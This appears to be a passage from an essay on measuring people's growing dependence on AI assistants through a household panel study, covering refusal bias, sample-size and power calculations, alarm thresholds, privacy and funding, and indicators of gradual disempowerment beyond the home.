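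Nobody knows how the 100 people who refused would have done. The true figure could be anywhere from 72% (360 out of 500), if none of them could have managed, to 92% (460 out of 500), if all of them could. So 90% is close to the most optimistic estimate.

Researchers can narrow the range by offering more money to the people who refused. If 60 of them then accept and 30 complete their tasks, 390 people are known to have managed and the outcome is unknown for only 40. The range shrinks to between 78% and 86%, which now excludes the original 90%.

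Refusals also need tracking from year to year. Suppose that the next year only 70% accept, and 90% of them again succeed. The reported success rate would still be 90%, but if everyone who refused would have failed, the rate among all those asked would be only 63%. The rise in refusals might be the only sign that something had changed, although a lower payment or a busier season could also explain it.

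### How many people it would take

People may learn from one pause how to cope with the next, so the panel should also recruit new households each year and compare them with earlier recruits. Suppose researchers want to detect a 10-percentage-point fall in the share of people who can manage.

The uncertainty is greatest when the share is near a half. With 400 people in each of two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is then:

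√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

By the usual standard, researchers would treat a difference as real if it was more than about twice this, or 7 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 1 in 20 comparisons. If the true fall were 10 points, researchers would detect it about 80% of the time. With only 100 people in each sample, they would detect it less than 30% of the time and would usually report no change.

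A study of real households would need more people. The Brennans' two children probably have similar habits, so studying both would provide less information than studying two strangers. If researchers took two people from each home, and the correlation between their results was 0.3, the study would need 520 people instead of 400. If a fifth of those invited refused the pause, researchers would have to invite 650 people from 325 homes.

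Following the same people over time requires fewer participants than surveying a new sample each time, because each person is compared with themselves. If 13% of people lost the ability to manage without AI and 3% gained it, researchers could detect that 10-point fall with about 125 people who took part both times. But a panel that small would include too few pupils or people living alone to learn much about either group. Its results would also be misleading if the people who became most dependent dropped out first.

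### Deciding when to act

A fall of 10 points is only a convenient example. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on gradual disempowerment, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions, and for thresholds that show when individual dependence adds up to a loss of influence in institutions. The studies of older household technologies cannot supply such thresholds because none tested an early sign in advance.

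A panel that tracked many tasks would also produce false alarms. If it compared 20 tasks each year and nothing had changed, chance would produce about one apparent change a year. Researchers could wait for a second pair of samples to confirm each result, which would cut false alarms to about one every 20 years. But they would catch only about 65% of real 10-point falls instead of 80%, and would detect them a year later.

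An alarm's sensitivity should depend partly on the response it triggers. If a school responds to a fall in essay planning by setting one unaided essay a term, a false alarm does very little harm, so the school can act on weak evidence. Banning pupils from using AI would need much stronger evidence. A good early response would usually be to keep an older method available for longer, as with the school's paper notices.

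Thresholds should also differ between tasks. A smaller fall should count as a warning for skills people need to notice an assistant's mistakes, such as judging medical advice, than for skills such as formatting a bibliography.

### Privacy and money

Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the pilot's published results. The team identified no one, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Part of the protection comes from using a new random sample for each study, which prevents anyone from matching the same person across studies. A panel has to make those matches, so it cannot offer the same anonymity and would have to rely on consent and secure storage.

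Each person in a shared home should decide separately whether to take part and send their data directly to the researchers. Otherwise, a carelessly designed panel could give a parent access to a teenager's chats, just as the person who set up a smart speaker could read what others in the home had said to it. For most purposes, the researchers need only the time and type of each request, which software on the person's own device could extract without passing on the words. They would lose some detail, such as whether Mr Brennan accepted the firmer tone, and would have to ask about it during visits. People could also leave topics out, but the researchers should record how often they did.

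If each of the 650 people received £150 a year and visits to each of the 325 homes cost £400 a year, the total would be about £230,000 a year before analysts' salaries. These prices are invented but plausible. The total is small for a national survey but large for a university department. AI companies could easily afford it and already hold the logs. But a company that funds the research can influence which questions researchers ask, and it has an interest in the answers. It would be safer for several companies to pay into a fund controlled by an independent body, or for a national statistics office to run the panel.

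Statistics offices have sometimes started tracking a household technology too late to follow the change from the start. The British food survey, for example, did not cover microwaves until many households already had one. Many families already use AI assistants every week, and each year without a panel survey makes it harder to establish what those families could do without the assistants.

### What happens outside the home

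Interviews with the panel would miss most of what makes a technology indispensable. Interviewers might learn that the Brennans' bank had closed its telephone line, but not how many other banks were planning to do the same. Researchers could test directly whether alternatives to AI remained by sending people to complete 50 everyday tasks without it, such as disputing a bill, enrolling a child in school or appealing against a parking fine. If they could finish 46 one year and 38 the next, alternatives would be disappearing, even if every household in the panel still felt comfortable. Researchers could often find out earlier by asking organisations which services they planned to close.

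A loss of bargaining power would be even harder to detect by monitoring households. The clerk who has never used AI would pass every unaided test and have no AI use to give up during the pause, even if her employer were about to stop needing clerks. To detect the loss early, researchers would need data on how much of a government's revenue comes from wages, whether employers can replace workers who strike, and which decisions an AI system can make without a person's agreement.
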